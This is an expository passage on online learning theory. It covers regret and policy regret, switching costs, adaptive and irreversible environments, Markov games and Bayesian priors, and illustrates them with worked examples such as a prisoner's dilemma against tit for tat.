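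$$u(a,s)-u(b,s)=w(a,u(a,s))+w(b,u(b,s)),\qquad w(a,r)=r,\quad w(b,r)=-r,$$

and it observes each term on the right whenever it plays that action. The competitive ratio instead asks whether a reward was good compared with the others in the same state, and no sum of separately observed terms can answer that.

However, low regret guarantees nothing about the payoff at any single stage. In the running example, when s₁ occurs at one stage in ten, c has the highest average payoff, but an agent that plays c receives 1 at nine stages out of ten. This would break the machine that needs a payoff of at least 6 at every stage.

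The bounds also scale with the range of the rewards. If the reward for c in s₁ were a million instead of 100, the bound for exponential weights over 10,000 stages would be about 7,400 units a stage. An agent could then meet the bound without ever earning more than a or b can give, for example if s₁ occurred less than once in 200 stages.

### When the best action changes

Low regret guarantees little if no fixed action does well. Suppose Bob's wife wants tea for 5,000 evenings and then coffee for 5,000. Choosing the same drink every evening averages 5.5, so Bob can have no regret and still average only 5.5, though switching drinks once would have earned him 10 every evening. Exponential weights does perform this badly, because by evening 5,000 tea's total is so far ahead that coffee's takes almost another 5,000 evenings to catch up.

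The remedy is a stricter benchmark, the best sequence of actions with at most S switches. The learner could treat each such sequence as a single action. With two drinks, 10,000 evenings and at most one switch, there are 20,000 sequences. Because the bound depends on the logarithm of that number, it rises only from 0.05 to 0.20 payoff units an evening, and Bob would average at least 9.8. Allowing ten switches raises the bound to about 0.56.

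Keeping 20,000 weights is clumsy, and the number grows rapidly with S. Fixed Share, which Mark Herbster and Manfred Warmuth published in 1998, gets nearly the same result with one weight per action. After each update, the method takes a small fraction α of each action's weight and divides it among the other actions. This is equivalent to running exponential weights over all sequences of actions, with a smaller starting weight for sequences that switch more often.

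This keeps every action's weight from becoming too small to recover quickly. With α = 1/10,000 and a learning rate of 0.093, coffee keeps at least one ten-thousandth of the weight during the tea years. Within about 100 evenings of the change, Bob is as likely to serve coffee as tea. He is guaranteed to come within about 0.21 units of the best sequence with one switch.

Similar results hold for an agent that sees only its rewards. Exp4 extends Exp3 to any list of M rules that each recommend an action at every stage, and estimates each rule's shortfall from the action the agent played. Its regret bound is $\sqrt{2TN\ln M}$. With the 20,000 sequences as rules, this is about 0.57 units an evening, so Bob would average at least 9.4. Chase, Ito and Mehalel (2025) proved in *A Tight Lower Bound for Non-stochastic Multi-armed Bandits with Expert Advice* that no algorithm can guarantee regret of lower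 order than $\sqrt{TN\ln(M/N)}$ for every list of M rules. An earlier algorithm achieves this rate. For the case of S switches, Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi report that Exp3.P attains regret of order $\sqrt{TNS\ln(TN/S)}$.

Schlag and Zapechelnyuk (2017), in *Dynamic Benchmark Targeting*, object to measuring regret only from the first stage. On evening 5,001, Bob's past results are very good but his prospects are very poor. If he could reconsider, he would rather discard his records and start again. Schlag and Zapechelnyuk therefore require a rule to do well from every stage onward, after every history. The agent discounts future rewards, and its discounted average reward must come within some error of each benchmark's.

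By this standard, exponential weights on the whole past has an error of at least half the range of the payoffs, however patient the agent is. Nature can show Sun for so long before switching to Rain that, viewed from the switch, the payoffs after the agent adjusts have little discounted weight. Only an agent that does not discount at all avoids this.

Schlag and Zapechelnyuk conclude that it can be optimal to forget. In their rule, the agent randomly chooses how many recent stages to use, up to a maximum m, and applies exponential weights to those stages alone. For an agent that decides daily, discounts at 5 percent a year and has two benchmarks, they set m at 420 days and prove an error of at most 4.3 percent of the payoff range, or about 0.4 units for Bob. The proven error is 7.8 percent for restarting at fixed intervals, because Nature can change the best action halfway to the next restart,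 and 7.0 percent for letting old observations fade exponentially.

Memory can also be too short. If the agent looks back over only a few days, chance runs of Rain in a sunny climate will repeatedly mislead it. A window of fixed length also fails because Nature can cycle in step with it, causing an error that does not vanish however long the window is. The best memory lengthens as the agent becomes more patient, but more slowly than the span of future days it cares about.

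The proofs require that the agent's actions do not affect the states or the benchmarks' recommendations, and that the future has no known end. If an agent that doesn't discount knows that stage T is the last, it has only one guess left at that stage and can guarantee only half the range, while one of Rain and Sun is certain to be right.

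## When the state responds to what the agent does

The competitive-ratio policy and Exp3 both keep their guarantees when Nature reacts to the agent. However, those guarantees only compare the agent's actions with other actions in the states that occurred, so they don't account for whether the agent's actions led to better or worse states.

### A prisoner's dilemma against an opponent who copies

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Let the agent be one player and Nature the other, so that the state is the opponent's move. The agent's payoffs are:

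| Agent's action | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 4 | 1 |
| Defect | 6 | 2 |

Defecting gives a higher payoff in both states. The competitive ratio is therefore 1, a stage is good only if the agent defects, and an agent that always defects has zero regret on every sequence of states.

Now suppose the opponent plays tit for tat, cooperating at the first stage and then copying the agent's previous move. An agent that always defects earns 6 at the first stage and 2 at every later stage. An agent that always cooperates earns 4 at every stage, yet all its stages are bad and its regret after T stages is 2T.

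Every low-regret policy does about as badly here as steady defection. Suppose the agent cooperates n times in T stages. Defecting would have earned at least 1 more each time, given the opponent's move, so the regret $R_T$ is at least n. The opponent cooperates at the first stage and after each of the agent's cooperative moves, which makes at most n + 1 times. The agent earns at most 6 at those stages and at most 2 at the others, so

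$$\text{total reward}\;\le\;2T+4(n+1)\;\le\;2T+4(R_T+1).$$

Exp3's expected regret over 10,000 stages of this game is at most about 833 payoff units, so its expected payoff is at most 2.34 per stage. The rule for the safety level also ends in defection. It might cooperate and receive 4, defect and receive 6, defect again and receive 2, cooperate and receive 1, and then defect forever.

### Policy regret

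Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, proposed a benchmark that takes Nature's reactions into account. Let $s_t(a_1,\dots,a_{t-1})$ be the state that Nature chooses at stage t after those actions. Policy regret is

$$P_T=\max_a\sum_{t=1}^{T}u\bigl(a,\,s_t(a,\dots,a)\bigr)-\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_{t=1}^{T}u\bigl(a_t,\,s_t(a_1,\dots,a_{t-1})\bigr)\Bigr].$$

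Ordinary regret would use $s_t(a_1,\dots,a_{t-1})$ in the first sum too. It compares the agent with someone who plays $a$ while Nature keeps reacting to the agent's real actions, which nobody could do. Arora and colleagues point out that an agent can also keep its ordinary regret low by "learning how to make its competitors look bad". If Nature answers some action by making every action equally bad at the next stage, the agent can do this by repeating that action.

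Against tit for tat, steady defection has a policy regret of 2T − 4 and steady cooperation has none. The bound on total reward implies that $P_T+4R_T\ge 2T-4$, so no policy can keep both kinds of regret small. In *Policy Regret in Repeated Games*, Arora, Dinitz and colleagues (2018) proved that the two can conflict in this way, but that the conflict disappears when both players use low-regret algorithms whose choices depend little on the last few moves, such as Exp3. The result does not cover tit for tat, which depends entirely on the last move. Their version of policy regret changes only the agent's last m actions, so it does not count what the agent could gain by slowly training a learning opponent over thousands of stages.

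The benchmark is still a single fixed action, and switching between actions can sometimes do better. For example, if defecting against a cooperator paid 9 instead of 6, alternating between cooperating and defecting would average 5 against tit for tat, more than always cooperating or always defecting.

### When the first action decides everything

No policy can keep its policy regret sublinear against every reactive Nature. Arora and colleagues prove this with a Nature that remembers only the agent's first action. In a variant of their example, there are N actions and two states: a good state, where every action gives a reward of 10, and a bad state, where every action gives a reward of 1. Before play starts, Nature picks a winning action at random. The first state is bad. If the agent's first action is the winning one, all later states are good. Otherwise, they are all bad.

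The agent has no information when it makes its first move, so its chance of opening with the winning action is 1/N whatever its policy. An agent that always played the winning action would earn 10 at every stage after the first. Averaged over Nature's choice, the policy regret of every policy is therefore

$$9\Bigl(1-\frac1N\Bigr)(T-1).$$

With two actions, this is 4.5 units per stage. Ordinary regret is zero in every run, and every stage counts as good, because all actions give the same payoff in each state.

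Nature can also defeat a particular algorithm without such a trap. Arora and colleagues describe an adversary that copies Exp3's calculations and sets each action's loss equal to the probability that Exp3 will play it next. Exp3's probabilities become uniform and its loss grows linearly, although repeating any one action would have kept the total loss sublinear.

### Holding an action over a block of stages

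An agent can do much better if the state depends only on its last m actions and the date. The method of Arora and colleagues divides the T stages into blocks of length τ. An ordinary low-regret algorithm picks one action per block, the agent repeats it throughout the block, and the algorithm receives only the block's average reward.

Blocks of three stages already reverse the comparison in the prisoner's dilemma:

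| Action for three stages | If the agent cooperated just before | If the agent defected just before |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 4 + 4 + 4 = 12 | 1 + 4 + 4 = 9 |
| Defect | 6 + 2 + 2 = 10 | 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 |

Cooperation now pays more in both columns, so a low-regret algorithm learns to cooperate.

In general, the first m stages of a block still reflect the previous block's action. After that, the states are the same as if the agent had played the current action from the start. With rewards rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the first m stages of all the blocks together distort the comparison by at most mT/τ. If the underlying algorithm has regret R(J) over J stages, then for τ > m,

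$$P_T\;\le\;\tau\,R\!\left(\frac T\tau\right)+\frac{mT}{\tau}+\tau.$$

For Exp3, $R(J)=\sqrt{2JN\ln N}$, so the first term is $\sqrt{2\tau TN\ln N}$. Longer blocks increase this term and reduce the second. When τ is of order $T^{1/3}$, both terms are of order $T^{2/3}$.

Tit for tat has m = 1. Over 10,000 stages, the best block length is about 24, and the bound guarantees the agent an average of at least 3.37. Over a million stages, blocks of about 113 guarantee at least 3.86. The agent can use blocks of order $T^{1/3}$ without knowing m, but the bound then grows in proportion to m + 1. If it knows m, it can choose a better block length, and the bound grows only as $m^{1/3}$.

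Arora and colleagues did not know whether a better rate was possible, but $T^{2/3}$ is essentially the best that an agent can guarantee when it sees only its own rewards. The proof uses a very mild form of memory, in which the agent loses a fixed amount of reward whenever it changes its action.

Suppose two actions have payoffs that drift up and down together, with one always better by $T^{-1/3}$. The agent can't tell from a reward alone whether it chose the better action or both payoffs are currently high. *Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries* (2013) explains that the agent can learn which action is better only by switching between them. It needs about $T^{2/3}$ switches to detect so small a difference, and each switch reduces its payoff, for a total loss of about $T^{2/3}$. If it switches less, it loses $T^{-1/3}$ per stage on average, which adds up to about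 the same total over $T$ stages.

That proof let the payoffs drift outside any fixed range. *Bandits with Switching Costs* (2013) proved the same rate for losses between 0 and 1, up to logarithmic factors. Gan (2026), in *Optimal Bandits with Switching Costs*, then found the exact rate for Nature with a fixed sequence of losses. It is

$$\frac{N^{1/3}T^{2/3}}{\log^{2/3}(2+T/N)}$$

up to a constant, or T if that is smaller. Simple blocks are therefore slightly wasteful. Gan's algorithm makes up to four switches at random times within each block and gives more weight to the rewards around a switch, where the common drift has had little time to act. This improvement applies to switching costs, and Gan does not extend it to every Nature with a short memory. An agent that sees the payoffs of all its actions doesn't need to switch to compare them, and its switching costs and regret need only grow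 as √T.

### Mistakes that cannot be undone

Trying both actions can be a mistake. Poland and Hutter (2005), in *Universal Learning of Repeated Matrix Games*, describe an "unfair" environment with two actions, 0 and 1. The agent loses nothing as long as it repeats its first action, as in 00000 or 111. Once it switches, as in 001, it suffers the maximum loss in every later round, whatever it does.

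Suppose an agent starts with action 0 and faces one of two environments. In the unfair one, it receives 5 at each stage until it first changes its action, and 1 at every stage after that. In the ordinary one, action 0 always yields 5 and action 1 always yields 10. An agent that never explored would do perfectly in the unfair environment but fail in the ordinary one. As long as the agent plays 0, it sees only 5s in both, so it can't tell which one it is in.

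Let q be the probability that the agent tries action 1 in the first T/2 stages. In the unfair environment, an agent that tries it loses at least 4 per stage in the second half, so the expected loss is at least 2qT. In the ordinary environment, an agent that doesn't try it loses 5 per stage in the first half, so the expected loss is at least 2.5(1 − q)T. For any q, at least one of these expected losses is 1.1T or more. Exploring more cautiously doesn't avoid this, because trying action 1 once is enough to cause the loss in the unfair environment.

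Poland and Hutter respond by changing the benchmark. They compare the agent's earnings with what an expert (a rule that recommends an action at each stage) could earn by taking over in the agent's present situation. After 001 every expert does badly, so the agent's poor results no longer count against it. This makes a guarantee possible, but it doesn't protect the agent from the damage.

When the environment reacts, short-term results are not enough to judge an expert. Poland and Hutter credit this insight to an earlier paper by de Farias and Megiddo, *How to Combine Expert (and Novice) Advice When Actions Impact the Environment?* Its motivating case was tit for tat, where judging an expert by its next reward always favours defection. *Exploration-Exploitation Tradeoffs for Experts Algorithms in Reactive Environments*, also by de Farias and Megiddo, presents a general method in which the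 agent follows the chosen expert for a whole phase, judges it by its average reward over that phase, and makes the phases longer as play continues. The phases eventually outlast any fixed memory Nature may have, so the agent never needs to know m. As Arora and colleagues note, the analysis assumes that the agent can, at any point in the game, learn the true value of any constant action by repeating it long enough. The unfair environment violates this assumption.

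Poland and Hutter combine growing phases with random exploration. With a finite set of experts, their algorithm's average loss exceeds the best expert's by an amount of order $T^{-1/10}$, so halving this excess takes about 1,000 times as many stages. *Defensive Universal Learning with Experts* reports that the rate can be improved almost to $T^{-1/3}$ per stage, for a total close to the $T^{2/3}$ of fixed blocks.

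In simulations of up to 20,000 rounds, the algorithm learned to cooperate with tit for tat and even with an opponent that cooperated only after three cooperative moves in a row. Two copies of the algorithm playing each other usually settled on mutual defection.

### Environments that forgive

Ryabko and Hutter (2008), in *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence*, ask how easily an agent must be able to recover from its mistakes for learning to succeed. They let the environment depend on the whole history in any way and judge the agent by its long-run average reward.

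They call an environment recoverable if, after any finite sequence of actions, some policy can still reach the best long-run average. (The average may never converge, so the precise condition uses its upper limit.) Value-stability also limits the loss from recovering. Suppose one agent makes k possibly bad moves and then learns how the environment works, while another has played optimally all along. In a value-stable environment, the first can keep up with the second from then on, apart from an arbitrarily small loss per stage and a further loss that becomes negligible compared with k as k grows.

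Tit for tat is value-stable because an agent that returns to cooperation after any number of defections loses only 3 units, all at the first stage. A different opponent might demand one cooperative move for each defection before cooperating again. After k defections, the agent must then accept 1 instead of 4 for k stages, a loss of 3k. This opponent is recoverable but not value-stable, and the unfair environment is neither.

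Ryabko and Hutter prove that for any countable list of value-stable environments, a single policy achieves the best long-run average in each. If the environments are merely recoverable, a policy can come arbitrarily close to the best average infinitely often, but its average may fall well below that in between.

When the environments are deterministic, the policy acts on one environment as its working hypothesis. From time to time it picks another from the list that predicts a higher average and acts as if that one were true. If the policy doesn't achieve the predicted average, it rejects that environment and returns to the working hypothesis. If it does, it returns to the working hypothesis and tests both again with a smaller tolerance, until one of them fails. Only finitely many candidates come before the true environment on the list, so the policy eventually settles on the true one. Its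 later tests reduce the average less and less because the environment allows the agent to recover from them.

The theorem requires the true environment to be on the list, and it doesn't bound how long the agent will take to do well. Arora and colleagues describe the algorithm as intractable. They remark that a bound on Nature's memory serves the same purpose as fast recovery. If the memory covers m actions, any mistake stops mattering after m stages.

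### Benchmarks that react

Tit for tat is a good way to play the repeated prisoner's dilemma, but no fixed action can represent it. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) compares the agent with strategies that respond to the history of play, against opponents who also respond to it. In the paper's prisoner's dilemma, two tit-for-tat players earn 0.6 each per round, against 0.2 for mutual defection. The tit-for-tat players' ordinary regret grows linearly, but their regret relative to these responsive strategies grows sublinearly.

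This stricter standard cannot be met without further limits. Liu and colleagues prove that the benchmark strategy must not change too quickly over time, and that neither it nor the opponents may have perfect memory. Restricting opponents to looking back one round is not enough. If an opponent defects whenever either player defected in the previous round, a single defection by the agent makes it defect forever, because it keeps responding to its own defections. The bound for blocks avoids this problem by assuming that Nature's state depends on the agent's last m actions and not on earlier states.

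Liu and colleagues instead require the influence of earlier play to fade exponentially. Even then, one of their simpler algorithms, which measures changes of strategy one stage at a time, has a bound containing a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the history the algorithm tracks. In a two-player game with two moves each, this factor is about four million for ten rounds of history.

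A benchmark that reacts to outcomes can be hard to match even when Nature does not react to the agent. In *Chasing Ghosts*, Feige, Koren and Tennenholtz (2014) imagine a commuter who has three routes to choose from and whose choices don't affect traffic. A rule tells the commuter which route to take tomorrow based on how satisfactory today's was. The rule works perfectly if the commuter starts on the right route, but nobody knows which route that is.

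A driver who leaves the rule's path, or starts on the wrong route, sees the wrong rewards and can't work out where the rule would now be. No algorithm can guarantee regret below order $T/\log^{3/2}T$, even with only these three versions of the rule to compete with. Per stage, that bound takes about three billion stages to fall to half its value at one million. Feige and colleagues give an algorithm with sublinear regret, of order $T/\log^{1/4}T$ up to a smaller factor. Exp4 doesn't need to work out where a rule would be, because it assumes that every rule's current recommendation is available, whatever the agent did before.

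### When the environment has a persistent state

In a Markov decision process, each action also affects the next state. Researchers often divide play into episodes of H steps, with a fresh start each time, and let an adversary change the environment between episodes. With S states and A actions, there are $A^{HS}$ deterministic policies that choose an action from the current state and step. For five states, five steps and two actions, that is about 34 million policies.

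What the agent finds out after an episode largely determines how hard the problem is:

| Environment | Revealed after each episode | Best known or possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Known, fixed transitions; changing rewards | All rewards | √T regret, efficient |
| Changing transitions and rewards | All transitions and rewards | √T regret, but probably not efficient |
| Opponent that changes its policy arbitrarily but ignores the agent's | The moves made | Can take exponentially many episodes |
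| Opponent with a fixed rule for responding to the agent's policy | The moves made | Can take about as many episodes as there are policies |
| The same, but similar policies get similar responses | The moves made | √T policy regret |
| Opponent with unlimited memory | The moves made | Linear policy regret |

When the agent learns everything after each episode, it can calculate what every policy would have earned and run exponential weights over the policies. With 34 million policies and 10,000 episodes, the bound on average regret per episode is only about 3 percent of the largest possible reward in an episode. The difficulty is computation rather than data, because the agent has to maintain 34 million weights.

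A policy's expected reward is a linear function of how often it takes each action in each state at each step. If the transitions are fixed and known, the agent can therefore work with $HSA$ frequencies instead of $A^{HS}$ policies. This doesn't work when the transitions change, because the same policy then produces different frequencies in each episode.

The usual evidence that no other shortcut exists comes from a problem called learning parity with noise. Suppose an episode has 100 steps, and the state consists of the step number and a bit that starts at 0. Nature draws 100 random bits for the episode, one for each step. At each step the agent can use or skip Nature's bit, and using it flips the state's bit if Nature's bit is 1. At the end, the agent earns 1 if the state's bit matches a label. The label is the parity of Nature's bits at a hidden set of steps, except that Nature reverses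 it in 10 percent of episodes.

A fixed policy that uses exactly the hidden positions earns 0.9 on average, while guessing earns 0.5. After 10,000 episodes with full feedback, exponential weights over all policies would guarantee an average of about 0.82, but it would need about $2^{200}$ weights. An efficient low-regret algorithm could also efficiently predict the labels of new bit strings. The agent could find the hidden positions by solving linear equations if there were no noise, but nobody knows a polynomial-time method that works with noise, and some cryptographic schemes depend on there being none. If learning parity with noise is hard, this problem is computationally hard even though it is statistically easy.

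The problem can become statistically hard when the agent sees only the moves made. Nguyen-Tang and Arora (2024), in *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries*, study an agent and an opponent whose moves jointly determine the rewards and the next state. Even an opponent that ignores the agent and picks from a small set of L policies can force regret of order

$$\sqrt{T\,(SA/L)^L},$$

where the game has SA + S states in total. With S = L = 30 and two actions, the factor multiplying T is $2^{30}$, about a billion. Up to a constant, the agent then needs about a billion episodes before this lower bound drops below one unit per episode. More computing power doesn't help, because the agent never sees the moves the opponent would have made elsewhere.

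Even when the opponent follows a fixed response rule instead of changing arbitrarily, its response to one policy may reveal nothing about its response to any other. A government whose citizens respond to tax policies this way, for example, would have to search for the best policy by trying them one at a time. Nguyen-Tang and Arora prove that in this case the agent's regret must grow polynomially with the number of policies. They also give algorithms with √T policy regret for opponents that respond similarly to similar policies.

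### Partial observation and policy regret in 2026

Arora (2026), in *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games*, extends these results to an agent that sees only signals about the hidden state. The opponent responds to the agent's last m policies and receives signals of its own. Arora's algorithm achieves policy regret of order

$$H\sqrt{\bar\beta\,d\,T}+mH\log T,$$

ignoring logarithmic factors in the first term. Here d measures how many essentially different things the agent may have to learn, and $\bar\beta$ reflects how closely a model must fit the data to remain plausible.

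The algorithm keeps a set of models that fit the data reasonably well. It picks the model and policy with the highest predicted reward and uses that policy for a whole epoch. It doesn't use the first m − 1 episodes of an epoch as data because the opponent is still responding partly to earlier policies. The maximum length of an epoch doubles each time, but the algorithm tests the optimistic model against the epoch's results and ends the epoch early if they contradict it. Without this test, the agent could spend a constant share of its episodes on a policy chosen from a badly wrong model.

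The rate is $\sqrt{T}$ rather than the $T^{2/3}$ of the switching-cost problem because the opponent's response rule never changes. Old data stay valid, so the agent can compare two policies without repeatedly switching between them. The $T^{2/3}$ lower bound for switching costs used payoffs that drift.

Arora also proves a lower bound of order √(dT), so the dependence on d and T cannot be improved. The proof uses an ordinary bandit problem, in which the first action determines which arm's reward the agent gets and the opponent always makes the same move. However, d can be very large. In the general finite case, Arora's bound on d includes the number of possible signal sequences for each player over a short window. With ten signals per player and a window of three steps, these sequences alone contribute a factor of a million.

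The theorem assumes favourable conditions: short runs of signals are enough to distinguish one model of the environment from another, the opponent's response varies smoothly with the agent's policy, and the true model is among those the agent considers. Every episode also starts afresh from the same distribution of hidden states, so a bad policy affects later episodes only until the opponent forgets it.

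## What a prior buys in the same game

Arora's algorithm keeps a set of plausible models and acts on the most optimistic one, whereas a Bayesian agent gives each model a probability and acts on the probability-weighted average.

### From a prior to an action

Suppose first that the agent knows its payoff table. All it then needs at each stage is the probability p that the next state is s₁. In the running example, a pays 6 in both states, b pays 50 or 5, and c pays 100 or 1, so their expected payoffs are

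$$6,\qquad 5+45p,\qquad 1+99p.$$

The agent plays a when p is below 1/45 (about 2.2 percent), b when p is between 1/45 and 2/27 (about 7.4 percent), and c above that.

The agent computes p from its prior and the record of play. Suppose it believes that the states are independent draws with a fixed but unknown chance of s₁, and initially considers every value of that chance from 0 to 1 equally likely. After k occurrences of s₁ in n stages, Bayes' rule gives p = (k+1)/(n+2). The agent starts with c. If only s₂ occurs, it switches to b after 12 stages and to a after 44. If s₂ occurs at random, on average once in 1,000 stages, the agent stays with c and averages about 99.9, whereas the rule for the safety level ends up with 6.

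In general, a hypothesis ν gives the probability of whatever the agent will see next, after any history and any action. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, write the agent's overall prediction as a mixture ξ of its hypotheses:

$$\xi(e\mid h,a)=\sum_{\nu}w(\nu\mid h)\,\nu(e\mid h,a),\qquad w(\nu\mid h,a,e)=w(\nu\mid h)\,\frac{\nu(e\mid h,a)}{\xi(e\mid h,a)}.$$

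Here h is the history, a is the action, and e is what the agent sees afterwards. The second formula is Bayes' rule, so a hypothesis gains weight when it assigned the observation a higher probability than the mixture did. The agent then follows the policy with the highest expected total reward under ξ. If the agent doesn't know the payoff table at the start, its hypotheses include possible tables.

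### Every undominated policy has a prior

The safety level selects *a*, the competitive ratio selects *b*, and minmax regret selects *c*. Each of these is also the Bayesian choice for some value of *p*, although none of the three criteria uses probabilities. Abraham Wald proved a general result of this kind, the complete class theorem.

One policy dominates another if it does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. A policy is admissible if no other policy dominates it. When there are finitely many possible environments, every admissible policy is Bayes-optimal for some prior, as Chaganty (1986) states in *On The Elementary Theorems of Decision Theory*.

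The proof is geometric. In the running example, actions a, b and c are the points (6, 6), (50, 5) and (100, 1), with the payoff in s₁ on the horizontal axis and the payoff in s₂ on the vertical axis. Randomising over the actions can produce any point in the triangle between them. The undominated choices lie on the triangle's upper right boundary, which runs from a to b and from b to c. For a given p, all choices with the same expected payoff lie on a straight line, and the Bayesian choice is where the highest such line touches the triangle. Because the triangle is convex, every point on that boundary lies on a line that touches the triangle without crossing it, and the slope of that line gives the prior.

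Tossing a fair coin between a and c is not on the boundary, so no value of p makes it optimal. It pays 53 in s₁ and 3.5 in s₂ on average. Playing b with probability 0.94 and c otherwise pays the same in s₁ but 4.76 in s₂.

By Chaganty's version of the minimax theorem, some policy with the best worst case is also Bayes-optimal for a "least favourable" prior, the one under which the best achievable expected result is worst. Suppose loss is measured over one stage, as the shortfall from the best payoff in the actual state. Action c has a worst loss of 5. An agent that plays c with probability 49/54 and b otherwise has an expected loss of about 4.63 in both states, which is the lowest worst case available. The least favourable prior is p = 2/27, where b, c and every mixture of them have the same expected loss, so the prior alone gives the agent no reason to randomise.

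The theorem also applies to the repeated game, because Nature has only finitely many deterministic strategies, including reactive ones, over T stages with a known payoff table. For any policy, including exponential weights, some Bayes-optimal policy earns at least as much in expectation against every strategy of Nature. A designer who wants a worst-case guarantee on expected reward can therefore search only among Bayesian policies without weakening that guarantee. This is a strong argument for priors, but the designer must still find the right one, which may change with T.

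With infinitely many environments, an admissible procedure need not be optimal for any prior. Duanmu and Roy (2021), in *On Extended Admissible Procedures and Their Nonstandard Bayes Risk*, explain that this already happens when the unknown is an ordinary real number. Suppose a statistician estimates the mean of a normal distribution with variance 1 from one observation x and wants a small squared error. A normal prior centred on 0 with variance K leads to the estimate xK/(K+1), which pulls x towards 0. The natural estimate, x itself, is the limit of these estimates as K grows, and it is admissible but not optimal for any prior.

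Under some conditions on the loss and the data, every admissible rule is a limit of Bayes rules. The converse is false. Charles Stein showed that in three or more dimensions the natural estimate is dominated, even though it is a limit of Bayes rules. Duanmu and Roy remove the technical conditions by letting priors use infinitely large and infinitely small numbers. They prove that a rule is within an infinitesimal of Bayes-optimal for such a prior exactly when no other rule beats it by a fixed margin in every environment, which is true of every minimax rule.

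A Bayes-optimal policy can be dominated if its prior gives some environment no weight. An agent certain of s₁ has no reason to prefer an action with payoffs (10, 5) to one with payoffs (10, 1).

### What a grain of truth guarantees

A prior has a grain of truth if it gives the true environment μ a positive weight w(μ). The standard measure of how well the agent then predicts is log loss, which charges −ln q when something happens to which the agent had given probability q. The mixture includes μ with weight w(μ), so the probability it gives to any sequence of observations is at least w(μ) times the probability μ gives to it. Taking logarithms,

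$$\text{log loss of }\xi\;\le\;\text{log loss of }\mu+\ln\frac{1}{w(\mu)}.$$

If the agent's prior gives the true environment a weight of one in 1,000, the agent's total log loss exceeds that of an agent that knew the truth by at most 6.9, however long the game lasts. With a weight of one in a million, the limit is 13.8. A standard inequality implies that whenever the agent's probability for some event at the next stage is wrong by more than 10 percentage points, the expected excess loss at that stage is more than 0.02. With a weight of one in 1,000, such errors can therefore occur at no more than about 345 stages on average.

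The inequality for log loss also holds on every individual sequence when any hypothesis on the list replaces μ. In that form it is a regret bound and doesn't require a grain of truth. The truth has to be on the list only to infer accurate forecasts from low loss.

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a stronger result in 1962 about two people who hold different probabilities and watch the same data. If every event with positive probability for the first person also has positive probability for the second, then their forecasts of the entire future eventually agree, with probability one under the first person's probabilities. If those probabilities are the true ones, the second person learns the truth. The second person's prior satisfies the condition whenever it contains a grain of truth.

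In a coin-flipping example from QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, one observer initially gives heads a probability of 0.11 and the other 0.89, while the true chance is 0.65. After 600 flips, their forecasts for the next flip differ by only about 0.01. But they still assign probabilities that differ by 0.23 to some events concerning the long-run frequency of heads.

Blackwell and Dubins's theorem doesn't apply to this coin, because both observers spread their priors smoothly over all possible chances and so give probability zero to a long-run frequency of exactly 0.65. Their forecasts converge anyway, for reasons specific to independent flips. A grain of truth is therefore sufficient for learning but not necessary. But if two observers are each certain of a different chance, their forecasts never get any closer.

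In a game, the agent's forecasts become accurate only along the path it follows. The agent in the earlier example earns 5 a stage from action 0 and can't tell whether switching to action 1 would yield 10 (the ordinary environment) or cut every later reward to 1 (the unfair one). If the agent assigns probability w to the ordinary environment, switching gives an expected reward of about 10w + (1 − w) per stage in a long game, so the agent should switch if w is above 4/9.

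With w = 0.3, the agent never switches. It correctly predicts a reward of 5 at every stage, and its weights never change. If the environment is the ordinary one, it forgoes 5 units per stage forever. Still, no policy can do well in both environments, and the prior at least gives the agent a reason to choose one policy over another.

### When the other players learn too

If Nature is another player who is also learning, merging can lead the two toward a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain by changing strategy alone. Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, study players who know their own payoffs, hold beliefs about each other's strategies and play a best reply to those beliefs. If each player's beliefs are compatible with the strategies the others use, everyone eventually predicts future play accurately. Each player's strategy is then a best reply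 to nearly correct forecasts, so play approaches an equilibrium.

The players don't need to share a prior or start near equilibrium, but the theorem doesn't establish which equilibrium they reach. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, permanent defection is an equilibrium, and if the players are patient enough, so is cooperation backed by the threat of defection.

Kalai and Lehrer's condition implies approximate equilibrium play in an infinite game, but in *A comment on 'Rational learning lead to nash equilibrium'*, Sandroni and Werlang show that it does not when the game is long but finite.

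The harder problem is to give both players a grain of truth at once. Suppose two players each choose a bit, one hoping to match and the other hoping to differ, and each assumes that the other tosses a coin of unknown bias. Each then plays a best reply to the other's record, so neither is tossing a coin. Meulemans and colleagues point out that adding each player's actual policy to the other's list of hypotheses may not solve this, because it changes the forecasts and therefore the best replies, which may again be missing from the lists. The players need a class of hypotheses that contains the best replies to beliefs over that same class.

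Meulemans and colleagues credit earlier work with constructing such a class, and they construct another for agents that also predict their own actions. But the condition can fail in very simple settings. *Impossibility of predicting* (2012) presents games in which rational players who lack some information about the game almost never learn to predict each other, even approximately, and almost never come close to equilibrium.

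### Planning for a Nature that reacts

Low-regret policies ended up near mutual defection against tit for tat because they compare actions only in the states that occurred. A Bayesian agent's hypotheses also cover what Nature would do after actions the agent has not taken, so the agent can plan around Nature's reactions.

Take the same payoffs as before: 4 for mutual cooperation, 6 for defecting against a cooperator, 1 for cooperating with a defector and 2 for mutual defection. The agent knows that the game lasts 100 stages and considers two hypotheses: the opponent plays tit for tat, or it cooperates whatever happens. As long as the agent cooperates, it can't tell which is true. Here are two plans:

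| Plan | Total against tit for tat | Total against an unconditional cooperator |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate for 99 stages, then defect | 402 | 402 |
| Defect once, cooperate once, then act on the opponent's reply | 401 | 598 |

The second plan is an experiment. If the opponent punishes the first defection, the agent goes back to cooperating until the last stage and has lost a single unit. If it doesn't, the agent defects for the rest of the game. The experiment is worth making if the agent gives the unconditional cooperator a probability above 1/197, or about half a percent. (When that probability is above one half, it is better still to defect at the second stage too.)

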